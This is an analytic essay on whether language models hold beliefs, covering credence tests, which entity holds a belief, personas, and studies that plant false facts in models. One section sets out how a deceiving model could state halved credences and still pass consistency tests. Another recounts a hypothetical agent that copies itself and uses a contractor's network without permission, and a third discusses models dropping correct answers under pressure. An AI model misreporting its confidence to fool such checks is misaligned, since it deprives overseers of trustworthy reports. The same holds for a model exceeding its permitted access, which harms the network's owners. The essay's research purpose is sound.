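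### An incomplete report that still predicts

These results conflict much less than they seem to with Yamin and colleagues' finding that sufficiency failed every time. Sufficiency fails even if the decisions contain only a small but reliable amount of information beyond the stated probability. A stated probability could predict nine decisions out of ten, and the remaining decisions could still contain some information about who is ill.

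Random variation in the report would produce such a leftover even in a model with a stable credence. In Yamin and colleagues' experiments, repeated requests for the same probability typically varied by about 0.1. Suppose a model states 0.3 for a group of patients, but its latent belief is 0.2 for some of them and 0.4 for others. When it makes decisions in separate conversations, it will tend to pick out the patients at 0.4. Sufficiency therefore fails even though the model is hiding nothing and its report is right on average. Averaging several reports would reduce this problem.

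Smolin and Wilder's results support this explanation. After accounting for the latent belief inferred from all 16 answers, they found that a capable model's decision revealed little more about the outcome, with average violations below 5% on their relative scale. The check is somewhat lenient, because the 16 answers include the decision under test. Differences between the models also matter, since Smolin and Wilder's strongest models were newer than Yamin and colleagues' and much newer than the ones that bet badly on Metaculus. Smolin and Wilder also chose the odds for the bets themselves, rather than taking them from a market.

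The best current evidence therefore suggests that a strong model's stated probability is a good but noisy measure of whatever guides its simple decisions. How far this extends to longer tasks is less clear. Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions about yes-or-no questions. Models' failure to abstain on hard exam questions also shows that a strong habit can override stated confidence.

### What a consistent deceiver could do

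Passing these tests does not prove that a report is sincere. Yamin and colleagues say that passing is closer to failing to show that the report is false, and that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass. A model with a credence of 0.8 that a patient is ill could state 0.4 and make decisions as if its credence were 0.4. It would need to give the same false figure in separate conversations, which it could do by following a simple rule, such as halving its credence.

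A model could pass Yamin and colleagues' tests even if it stated false credences and acted on its real ones. Suppose it always states half its real credence and treats patients whenever its real credence is above 0.6, which means whenever its stated credence is above 0.3. Sufficiency holds because the real credence is always double the stated one, and monotonicity holds because the two rise together. An observer who trusted the stated figures would conclude that the model worries more about missing an illness than it does. The tests allow this because they don't rely on any assumption about the model's values.

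Smolin and Wilder's instructed thresholds would catch that model if it followed them honestly. Told to screen patients with a probability of 20% or more, it would screen some for whom it had stated only 11%. A more careful deceiver would also use the halved figures when following the instruction, so its choices would match its statements. The diagnoses might show that 80% of the patients it rated at 40% were ill, but an honest model that was badly underconfident would produce the same record.

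### A causal definition of belief

Choices can also be used to define belief without numbers. In 2023 Ward and colleagues proposed such a definition for detecting deception in AI systems. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) explains that, under this definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false.

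The same work applies the definition to a war game in which one side has information that the other lacks, and the less informed side does best to attack if and only if its opponent retreats. Suppose the hidden information is the opponent's strength, and a weak army stands its ground, so its enemy holds back. The enemy is acting as it would if it had seen that the army was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that the army was weak. It therefore falsely believes that the army is strong. We can attribute this belief without asking the enemy anything, so the definition also applies to systems without language.

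For an AI system, an experimenter can often run the comparison directly by changing the input and checking whether the behaviour changes. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) points out that if an agent would act the same way whether a proposition was true or false, its behaviour cannot reveal whether it believes the proposition. For example, if an assistant recommends rest to every patient, its recommendations don't reveal what illnesses it believes they have. The definition also rules out believing a proposition and its negation at once, because the agent would have to act as though it had observed that the proposition was false, while also acting differently from how it would act in that case.

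The definition works well when an agent is nearly certain, but it gives odd results when stakes are unequal. The medical assistant described earlier has a credence of 0.9 that a drug is safe but advises against it because a bad reaction would be so harmful. It would give the same advice if it had observed that the drug was dangerous, and it would recommend the drug if it had observed that it was safe. By this definition, it believes that the drug is dangerous. Under Smolin and Wilder's prompts, a model with a credence of 0.15 that a patient has kidney disease should recommend screening when r is 9 but not when r is 4. It would count as believing that the patient is ill in one conversation and healthy in the other, although its evidence and credence were the same in both.

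*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* calls acting as though certain of something "acceptance", which seems a better name for what the definition captures. An engineer who designs a bridge to survive a great flood accepts, for her design, that the flood will come, even if she thinks it very unlikely. The difference matters for judging deception because Ward and colleagues' account requires that the deceiver does not believe what the victim falsely believes. A cautious assistant could meet that requirement merely by refusing to act on a claim it thinks is probably true.

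## Who holds the belief: the model, the conversation or the character

Most of these tests compare answers from separate conversations. A mismatch is an inconsistency only if the same believer gave both answers, and it is not at all clear that this is so with a language model.

Suppose a hospital opens two conversations with its medical assistant about the same patient. In one, the assistant puts the probability that a drug is safe at 0.9 and plans the patient's care around it. In the other, after reasoning differently, it puts the probability at 0.2 and looks for an alternative. Within each conversation, everything it says and does is consistent.

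If there is one believer, it is incoherent in the same way as Tom was about rain. It would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the drug is safe, and 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is not. Only one ticket pays out, so the believer loses 70 cents whatever happens. If there are two believers, each is coherent, and they disagree as two doctors might. One makes a small profit and the other loses its stake.

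The hospital pays for both tickets, so it loses 70 cents whether there is one believer or two. But a single believer has contradicted itself, whereas two believers have each reached a definite view, and at least one has misjudged the evidence.

### Four candidates

| Candidate | Behaviour that counts as its own | How long its beliefs last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trained model | Everything its weights produce, in every conversation | Until developers change the weights |
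| The instance | The replies in one conversation | Until the conversation ends |
| The character | The replies the model gives while playing that character | While the model plays the character, or for as long as it can return to it |
| The larger system | Replies, tool use and saved notes, across many sessions | As long as the notes survive |

Suppose a user mentions that she is allergic to penicillin. The trained model's weights stay the same, so they don't store this fact. The instance handling the conversation can use it until the conversation ends. A system that saves it to a file can use it next month, even if the developer has replaced the model by then.

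### The case for the conversation

Chalmers rejects the trained model as the holder of the belief for three reasons. It is an abstract mathematical object, which could exist without anyone running it. It does not change during a conversation, although whatever the user is talking to seems to learn. And it behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it.

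The hardware is also a poor candidate, because companies may send successive messages in one conversation to different data centres, and a single chip can handle many conversations at once. Chalmers wants something that processes the user's messages, lasts through the conversation and has coherent apparent beliefs. He settles on a thread, a series of processing steps in which each step passes the conversation so far to the next. This works as a kind of memory, so the thread continues even if the company switches models halfway through. He compares threads to the characters in the television series *Severance*, who have separate personalities at work and at home in one human body. Chalmers is inclined to think that psychological connections, more than physical ones, make someone the same person over time.

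Goldstein and Lederman reach a similar view by asking what best predicts behaviour. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that Goldstein and Lederman look for entities whose behaviour follows from a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. The trained model fails this test, but an instance does much better because an observer can expect it to be helpful, honest and harmless and to pursue the goals in its prompt.

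Instances of a model agree about a great deal, which might be a reason to attribute beliefs to the model itself. For example, the assistant may name Paris as the capital of France in a thousand conversations. Someone who attributes beliefs to each instance can reply that the shared weights give every instance the same belief, as a shared textbook might do for a class of students.

Jonathan Birch denies that any suitable holder of a belief lasts through a conversation. One step may run in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas, and he thinks the only continuity between them is a written record. He compares this to a doctor who takes over a patient and reads the notes, which does not make her a continuation of the previous doctor's mental life. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the new doctor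 presumably would continue it if she were an exact functional duplicate of the first with the same memories, which is closer to the relation between two copies of one model.

Beckmann and Butlin add that more than text connects the steps. As a model processes each token, it stores lists of numbers that it uses when processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones, the 101st token draws on 64,000 of these connections (8 in each of 80 layers for each of the 100 earlier tokens). The connections can carry plans as well as facts. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the model had written any of the line, so the plan did not yet appear in the transcript.

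If the conversation moves to another server running the same model, that server can rebuild almost exactly the same numbers from the transcript. A different model would compute different numbers, and might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that switching models replaces one mind with another, which counts against Chalmers's thread as the holder of the belief. Their argument should appeal most to representationalists. A behavioural criterion tests whether the new model's replies fit the beliefs that explained the old model's replies. A belief in the patient's allergy would probably pass, since the allergy is in the transcript, but an unwritten plan might not.

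Congdon divides the conversation further by imagining two models that take turns writing single tokens. He expects the result would still make sense, and concludes that threads, if they exist at all, exist at the level of individual tokens. But a believer that lasts for one token has no later behaviour for its beliefs to explain. If the two models did produce a coherent conversation, that would be a better argument for attributing beliefs to the conversation as a whole.

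### Branching a model's reasoning

Smolin and Wilder measured how much instances of the same model differ. They gave two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, 30 cases in each of their three domains. For each case, each model wrote five separate openings, in which it reasoned about the question without having to give a number. They then continued each opening five times and asked for a probability each time. This produced 25 reports per case, or 750 for each model in each domain.

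The intraclass correlation measures the share of the variation in reports about one case that comes from the opening. Suppose the model reports 0.3 and 0.5 for a patient after one opening, and 0.5 and 0.7 after another. These reports differ from their overall average of 0.5 by −0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2, so the average squared difference is 0.02. The averages for the two openings are 0.4 and 0.6, each 0.1 from the overall average, so the difference between openings accounts for 0.1², or 0.01, of the 0.02. The rest is variation between reports that share an opening. The intraclass correlation is therefore 0.01/0.02, or 0.5, ignoring a correction for small samples. It would be 1 if reports with the same opening never differed, and 0 if the opening made no difference.

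In the experiment, it was typically about 0.5. Smolin and Wilder then collected 20 openings per case and followed each with all 16 of their prompts. As before, they inferred a latent belief from the reports to predict the decisions, and from the decisions to predict the reports. The predictions were usually better than chance even when the evidence came from one opening and the predicted answers came from another. They generally improved, sometimes substantially, when both came from the same opening.

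Someone who knows how a model usually answers questions about a patient can therefore predict something about its answers in a new conversation, and someone who has read the reasoning in that conversation can often predict more. The figure of one half covers only variation within a single case, so instances might still agree closely about which patients are at high risk.

These results do not determine how many believers there are. One doctor can reach different conclusions about the same case on Monday and Thursday, and two doctors with the same training will often agree, so neither variation nor agreement settles the number. The prompt for each report also asked for reasoning first, so even the five reports that shared an opening came from conversations that had begun to diverge. Anyone who counts a new believer for every new text would have to count five believers for those reports.

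### Role play and personas

A language model can also play many characters, whose apparent beliefs conflict. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds compare this with the game of twenty questions. They argue that a model asked to think of an object without naming it never commits to one. Each answer it gives only narrows the set of objects that fit. Regenerating the final answer several times might produce different objects, all consistent with the earlier answers.

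"Role play with large language models" compares playing a character to a game of twenty questions in which the model answers without having settled on an object. In the same way, the paper argues, the model maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far and never commits to one. On this view, there is no more reason to attribute a character's beliefs to the model than to say that it had a particular object in mind during the game. The "rabbit" example, in which a model appeared to choose a rhyme before writing the line, suggests that a model can sometimes settle on a word in advance, so how far the comparison holds is partly an empirical question.

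Beckmann and Butlin think that more recent research shows that some characters are stable. They call these personas, meaning recognisable sets of dispositions that an observer can interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs and values. Much of the evidence comes from persona vectors. To find one, researchers record a network's internal numbers while the model displays a trait, such as malice, and again while it suppresses the trait. The vector is the difference between the two recordings. Adding it to the network's internal numbers makes the model more malicious in many unrelated conversations, and subtracting it makes the model less so.

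Chalmers uses "Aura" for the kind of entity that people tell him has emerged from their long conversations with a model, and that often claims to be conscious. Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in a model's internal numbers that separates its usual assistant role from more exotic ones. As a conversation drew the model into Aura-like behaviour, these numbers moved steadily away from the assistant end. When the researchers prevented this movement, the behaviour disappeared. Beckmann and Butlin also edited the numbers that one model had stored while writing its earlier replies as Aura. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always answered that it was a "ghost in the machine", while the edited model always answered that it was a language model.

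They use this evidence to propose two further candidates. On the instance-persona view, a new mind appears when the persona changes during a conversation. On the model-persona view, the same mind is present in every conversation where a given model adopts a given persona. A user who loses her account and gets the same model to adopt the Aura persona again would, on this second view, have recovered the Aura she knew.

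Memory is a problem for the instance-persona view. If the assistant learns of a penicillin allergy and then drifts into the persona Aura, Aura can still use that information. Beckmann and Butlin mention Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head. Most people think he was the same man afterwards, and he kept his memories. The case for treating Aura as a new believer is therefore weaker for the allergy than for matters on which the two personas disagree.

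The model-persona view faces the opposite problem. If one user credibly tells Aura that an event has happened, and another credibly tells it something incompatible, a single mind seems to believe both p and not-p. Beckmann and Butlin reply that such a mind would have many independent branches, whose different experiences explain their different beliefs, just as different experiences explain why a person believes different things at different times. That explains the contradiction, but an observer would still need to know which conversation Aura was in to predict what it would say about the event.

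Both views also assume that personas have reasonably clear boundaries. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) notes that Beckmann and Butlin themselves regard the evidence for this as preliminary. It also questions whether the everyday notion of an AI covers directions in a network's internal numbers. That is a fair point about what people mean when they say that Claude believes something, but an unfamiliar way of dividing up the system could still explain its behaviour better than a familiar one.

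### When an answer in character is evidence of belief

Keeling and Street defend the view that AI characters have beliefs by contrasting them with the characters in a game of Dungeons and Dragons. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. An observer can predict much of the game from what the Queen and the Bard believe and want. But assuming that only Roberta and Callum have minds explains the game just as well as assuming that the Queen and the Bard have minds too, and it also explains what happens when someone breaks character.

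Keeling and Street think that a chatbot has no counterpart to Roberta. Several copies of a model, or several different models, may contribute to one character, and outside dialogue a model can produce text that attributing a psychology to it does not help to predict. They therefore attribute the beliefs to the character, which they locate in the conversation. They deny that users merely imagine this character, as the castaway in the film *Cast Away* imagines that his volleyball, Wilson, is a friend. Two users can each predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request and see who was right, but two people who disagreed about Wilson's opinions would have nothing to check.

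This argument works best for the assistant that users normally meet. If that assistant plays Charles Darwin, Roberta's position has some merit, because one believer who is pretending is a simpler explanation than two believers, provided that it predicts the answers equally well.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models adopt 15 historical personas and tested them on claims that the persona would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light. They presented each claim as something the model had already said, then challenged it by saying that many experts disagreed. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, and used a probe to measure how far the model's internal response to such claims moved from the average for false statements (0) towards the average for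 true ones (1).

For comparison, they fine-tuned models on narrow harmful material, which can make a model malicious in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were as follows:

| Training | Movement towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| More intensive character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
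| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is only roughly comparable because the misaligned model was tested on different claims, and its 0.28 is for falsehoods about historical atrocities and the people behind them. The contrast between the first two rows is more informative. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered questions about its identity in character 98% of the time, but it gave up most of the character's false beliefs when challenged. Prompting alone also changed what models said without changing the probe's readings much. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may measure something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

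An answer given in character is weak evidence of belief until we test whether the same claim guides the system's answers outside the role. Suppose a user asks a medical assistant to play a Victorian doctor, and it recommends mercury for a fever. The user then says that her own child has a fever and asks what to do. If the assistant leaves the role and gives modern advice, its earlier recommendation shows only what it thinks Victorian doctors believed. If it still recommends mercury and works out a dose, the claim that mercury treats fever is guiding its advice outside the role.

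Congdon objects that a model's quasi-beliefs reverse as soon as a user tells it to act as a villain, which makes the notion of quasi-belief much less useful. But an actor's lines change just as quickly when he takes a new part, and nobody infers that his beliefs have changed. The objection applies only when the prompt also changes how the model reasons and responds outside the part.

### Systems with memory and teams of agents

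Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents with memory files satisfy even Fodor's inner-language theory of thought, because English serves as their inner language. But if the medical assistant saves a note about the allergy and never consults it, the note isn't a belief of the system, just as an unread letter isn't a belief of the person who received it.

Many systems also consist of several agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026) describes a hypothetical home assistant that tries to speed up the internet connection by making 17 copies of itself and consulting other companies' models. The group ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission, and it is unclear how many agents were involved. For legal purposes, Arbel and colleagues would count agents by their goals, which they illustrate with twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty does not care about Anna,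 punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law should treat them as two agents. If each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants, the law should treat them as one.

Copies of a model can share a goal without sharing a belief. Suppose one copy discovers that the network belongs to the contractor but never tells the copy that approves the connection. Both want faster internet, but only the first has this information. There would be a much stronger case that the whole system believed the network was the contractor's if the first copy had put its discovery in a record that all the copies used.

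### A limit on the number of believers

An observer can remove any contradiction by attributing the conflicting statements to different believers. If the medical assistant calls a drug safe in one sentence and dangerous in the next, the observer could attribute each sentence to a separate, coherent believer. But an observer who does this whenever answers conflict can never find an inconsistent believer, just as an observer who invents a new desire to explain every odd choice can never find an irrational agent.

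To avoid this, we should have a reason for the division other than the clash itself. A new conversation can provide one because it cuts off information from earlier conversations, and so can a change of persona that affects answers on many subjects. The division should also improve predictions enough to justify adding another believer, as Goldstein and Lederman's warning against dividing believers too finely implies.

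The hospital's two conversations meet the first requirement because neither has access to the other. To check the second requirement, the hospital could ask new questions in both, such as how closely to monitor the patient or what to tell her family. If the answers in the first conversation keep implying that the drug is safe and those in the second keep implying that it is dangerous, assuming two believers predicts the answers better than assuming one. If the answers in both conversations waver between safe and dangerous from question to question, assuming two believers explains nothing.

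## Mixed patterns of behaviour and intermediate verdicts

Deciding how many believers there are does not help with a system that wavers within one conversation. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant schedules doses of a drug and tells the family that the drug is safe, but then, without receiving any new information, marks it as dangerous when a nurse asks for a check of the same schedule. An observer who must say either that the assistant believes the drug is safe or that it doesn't will misdescribe part of its behaviour.

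### A belief as a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalism allows another answer. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel illustrates the view with the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this will tend to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. Some of these dispositions concern behaviour and some conscious experience. Others are cognitive, such as a tendency to draw conclusions from the belief or plan around it.

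All of these dispositions hold only if other things are equal. The believer may say nothing to a friend who is proud of her new dungarees, and may wear a pair to put off an unwelcome suitor. No list of the dispositions could be complete, but people who understand the belief can recognise new ones as they come up. On Schwitzgebel's view, anyone who has the pattern robustly, across a wide variety of situations, has the belief, and there is nothing more to having it. He compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain explains why she behaves as she does, but being an extravert is just having the pattern.

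A subject can also have only part of a pattern. A man might call plaid dungarees hideous and never buy them, but feel a secret delight whenever he sees a pair. Schwitzgebel thinks people's intuitions about such mixtures diverge, or that people treat them as in-between cases. The most accurate way to describe the man is to say which dispositions he has and which he lacks.

In another of Schwitzgebel's examples, from 2010, a driver called Ben learns that a bridge on his way to work is closed, but out of habit he keeps setting off towards it. He tells his colleagues without hesitation that the bridge is closed, and no single credence explains both what he tells them and where he drives. Suppose the detour adds 10 minutes to his journey and driving to the closed bridge and back adds 30. If Ben had a credence of 0.5 that the bridge was closed, he would expect to lose 15 minutes by trying it, so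 he should take the detour every morning. With a credence of 0.2 he would expect to lose only 6 minutes and should try the bridge, but then he would not tell his colleagues that it was closed.

Someone can be undecided without being an in-between case. If a historian concludes, after years of study, that a letter is as likely to be forged as genuine, she has the complete pattern of behaviour of someone with a credence of 0.5.

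### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel counts experience as part of the pattern, so he cannot say whether a language model believes anything without knowing whether it is conscious. He therefore introduces "belief*", which requires only the behavioural dispositions and the cognitive ones that can be defined through behaviour. Like Chalmers's quasi-belief, it sets consciousness aside, but Schwitzgebel gives a list of things to check. A language model has a belief* that Paris is the capital of France if:

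- it consistently says so when someone asks directly;
- it often says so when the fact bears on something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies the fact, claims not to know it or denies something that plainly follows from it;
- it usually draws obvious conclusions from the fact and its other beliefs*, when those conclusions matter to what it is writing;
- these dispositions stay fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against the fact.

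The conditions are deliberately imprecise, and a model can meet them for one subject and fail them for another. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, listed the atomic numbers, and ended the reply with the correct answer, cobalt. He thought models of that time probably had no belief* about manganese's neighbours but came close enough to having one about Paris. He saw no sharp line between the two cases and recommended attributing a belief* whenever that is good enough for the purpose at hand.

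### Planting false beliefs

To apply such a checklist, it helps to know where an apparent belief came from. Researchers can arrange this by planting a false claim in a model and seeing how much of the pattern comes with it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 claims of four grades of plausibility, usually planting one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. They compared three methods:

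- **Prompting:** Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 sets of instructions designed to convince the model of the claim, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- **Direct editing:** A program called AlphaEdit changed selected weights so that a subject, such as the best temperature for baking cakes, led to a new answer.
- **Training on synthetic documents:** AI systems wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated the claim as true. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

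One planted claim was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven to see whether it would use the claim in a task. They asked about safety procedures in commercial bakeries to see whether it would draw out the claim's indirect consequences. They also asked for rough estimates, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out.

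The remaining tests challenged the claim. In one, the researchers instructed the model to answer from common sense because it had just been trained on something false. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that contained the claim. In a third, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the claim over four turns. A judging model decided whether each answer fitted the false version of the facts or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. Discarding them makes the methods easier to compare but removes some of the answers that would reveal an in-between case.

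Direct editing did badly throughout, often producing one consequence of a claim without the rest. Prompting did about as well as training when the model only had to use the claim, but the model often gave the claim up under pressure. After training on documents, the model usually both used and defended the claim.

In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. One of the planted claims was that they had approved it by 52% to 48%. When the instructions said that the model had been trained on something false, the prompted model replied that the amendment had been defeated, while the model trained on documents repeated that it had passed by the same margin. When asked what was false in a text making this claim, the prompted model gave the real result. The trained model objected to a minor detail about when an abortion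 ban took effect and again said that the amendment had passed.

The results for training on documents also depended on how plausible the claim was:

| Grade of claim | Example | Number of claims | Could the trained model spot the falsehood in a text? | Could a specially trained probe tell the claim from a truth? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | 9 | Often | Yes |
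| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | 5 | Usually not | Yes |
| About events before the training data ended | Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf | 5 | Usually not | Not for 3 of the 5 |
| About events after the training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | 5 | Usually not | No |

The last grade is the easiest to plant because the model has no knowledge to overcome. Even before planting, the original model's answers often fitted these claims, since the real events had been surprising. Across all 24 claims, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most tests. A planted belief typically began to appear after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and adding more helped most with the egregious claims. When the researchers used 40,000 different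 documents to plant the egregious claim that most programmers skip any code marked "ignore below", 80% of the model's answers fitted it. When they repeated 2,000 documents instead, 50% did.

Extra reasoning made little difference. The researchers planted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and prompted it to examine its knowledge critically for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F. The model changed its answer partway through its reasoning at most 10% of the time.

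When the researchers put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, these models' belief fell only for the egregious claims. A person who read thousands of articles with that notice would presumably discount them. Believing a claim usually involves sensitivity to its source, and the models showed little sign of this during training.

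Within a conversation, the trained models did give up many of their planted claims when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. By Schwitzgebel's last condition, this does not count against belief*, since believers should change their minds when they meet good evidence. However, a search result supporting the false claim swayed the original model about as much, so the change may reflect a general tendency to repeat whatever a search returns.

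A belief planted by training should affect related beliefs and leave unrelated ones alone. *What happens when you train models on false facts* tested this with two small Llama models. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the change spread to related beliefs but also disturbed unrelated ones. In the 8-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs stayed stable, but the change did not always spread strongly to related ones. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, models trained on liberal or conservative conversations showed a political shift that faded as questions moved further from politics, yet it still affected their behaviour in a task that measured gender bias.

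*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* concludes that language models lack crisp beliefs and have something more like a collection of belief-like tendencies. It regards the choice of measures as the main problem in this research. A dispositionalist would agree about the measures but add that human beliefs are also collections of tendencies. In people, though, the tendencies usually occur together, so a few of them are a good guide to the others.

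### The inverse cube law

The clearest mixed case is the model trained to hold that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Under that law, doubling the distance between two bodies would divide the force between them by 8, rather than by 4 as under Newton's law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

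A dispositionalist can say that the model is an in-between case. It is disposed to calculate and estimate with the inverse cube law, but not to defend the law when it comes up for criticism. This is also the most useful description for a physics teacher, who could then let the model look for errors in an essay but not work out the orbit of a satellite. A credence of 0.5 would be a poor summary, because a student torn between the two laws would hedge or work out both answers, whereas this model uses the inverse cube law when calculating and rejects it when criticising.

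An interpretationist might suggest that the model believes Newton's law and goes along with the false one when a problem seems to call for it. Slocum and colleagues tested a version of this idea by telling an untrained model to pretend that a planted claim was true. It kept up the pretence in ordinary questions but did much worse when told to scrutinise its reasoning. It was also much more likely than the trained models to drop a claim when a false answer would cause real harm. But that second difference appeared for the subtle claims and the claims about events before the training data ended, so it does not rule out pretence about gravity. If pretence and sincere belief explain the model's behaviour equally well, an interpretationist can conclude that there is no fact about which law it believes.

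Representationalists will want to know what the network stores. It may contain both laws, with a physics problem activating one and a request for criticism activating the other. The model might then have two contradictory beliefs, each guiding a different activity. To support this, researchers would have to find the two states and show that altering one changes the calculations while altering the other changes the criticism. Schwitzgebel suspects that trying to count stored beliefs in this way creates false puzzles. He may be right for ordinary purposes, but someone trying to remove the false law would have good reason to find out whether there are two states or one.

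Slocum and colleagues looked inside their models with two kinds of probe. A standard probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, usually classified planted claims as true, except for the most egregious. It did so even for claims planted by prompting, which the model readily gave up under pressure, so a classification of "true" does not guarantee a robust belief. The second probe, trained specifically to separate planted falsehoods from truths, could do so for all but the most plausible claims, as the table shows.

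The researchers caution that a detectable difference need not mean disbelief. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, and the second probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement sounded. Similarly, a brain scan might distinguish things a person learned last week from things she learned at school, even though she believes both.

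### False facts in the prompt

Training a new model for every planted claim is expensive. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any statement placed in a marked slot in its instructions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in the slot before each document, and then tested it on facts that were not in those documents.

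An answer counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the slot or the instructions as its source. On simple questions, the rate of such answers rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.86 after training on 10,000 facts. When this trained model had to work out consequences or make rough estimates, it did nearly as well as models trained on a single fact, except with facts about events after its original training data ended.

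Under push-back, the model that read its facts from the slot kept asserting them less often than models trained on a single fact did. A user first asked the model whether it was sure, then said that authoritative references stated the opposite and told it to correct itself. A second stage of training, which rewarded the model for using a fact without naming its source, partly closed the gap but slightly reduced the model's success on questions that presupposed the true version.

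This second stage makes the results harder to interpret. If someone uses a piece of information without saying "I was told this", that is ordinarily some evidence that she has accepted it. The omission is much weaker evidence once researchers have rewarded it directly, because a model can learn to leave out a phrase without acquiring the rest of the pattern. A model can also act on information while still usually mentioning its source. After the first stage of training, a larger model with 27 billion weights acted on about 90% of the facts, but did so without mentioning the source at most 20% of the time.

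Sutradhar and Roger translated the numbers in the network's middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were common when the original model received a false fact, but in the trained model they were about as rare as with a true fact. This suggests that the trained model does not internally mark the fact as false, although it defends the fact less firmly than a model trained on that fact alone.

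### Giving up a correct answer

Models also abandon true claims. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried various persuasive strategies on six models over several turns, with questions about general facts, medicine and social bias. The smallest model, Llama 3.2-3B, was extremely compliant. A model that gives up a correct answer as soon as a user objects may still have believed it, because an objection can be evidence.

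Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in its answer, and users object to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. After an objection, its credence should fall to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.06), or 0.6, and it should keep its answer. If users instead object to 95% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, its credence should fall to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or about 0.32, and it should give up the answer. A model that yields to a pharmacist but not to an anonymous stranger may be weighing evidence well, while one that yields equally to both probably is not. Pal and colleagues found that models were only somewhat more likely to give up answers they were less sure of.

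When a model retracts a claim, its later behaviour can also help show what it has given up. Suppose an assistant gives the correct daily limit for paracetamol, 4 grams, but apologises and agrees when the user insists that the limit is 6 grams. The user then asks it to check a treatment plan that includes 5 grams a day. If the assistant approves the plan, the new figure is guiding its advice, and it has changed its mind at least for this conversation. If it warns that 5 grams is too much, the apology was only politeness, and most of the original pattern of behaviour is intact. If it approves the plan but advises the patient to have her liver tested because of the high dose, it is an in-between case of believing each limit.

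The same test would help with planted beliefs. A model that drops a planted claim when a user objects may have held it weakly, or it may drop almost any claim when challenged. To tell these apart, researchers need to know how often the model abandons a well-known truth when a user objects in the same words.

### What models say about themselves

A person's statements about her own mind are usually part of the pattern of behaviour that goes with belief. If she says "I believe the bridge is closed", we expect her to avoid it. A model's statements about itself can have quite different causes.

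Slocum and colleagues told some of their models that they had recently been trained on false information and asked them what it was. Models trained on the documents alone sometimes named the planted claim, but they did so about as often when told the information was true, so naming it was not good evidence that they recognised it as false. The documents had made the subject so prominent that the models brought it up whenever someone asked about their training. Adding ordinary web pages and taking a few other precautions made correct answers to this question rare. Asking models whether they had any surprising beliefs still often revealed the planted claim, probably because the documents so often called it surprising.

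In Sutradhar and Roger's transcripts, a model with a false fact in its instructions was asked how old Apple is. It wrote in its reasoning that it remembered Bill Gates founding the company in 1995, took the year to be 2023, and calculated that Apple was 28 years old. Its use of the date fits a belief about when the company was founded. Its claim to remember the date is false, because the date was in its instructions, so "I remember" can appear in a model's reasoning when nothing like remembering has taken place. People also forget where they learned things, however, so this mistake about the source does not show that the model lacked the belief about Apple.

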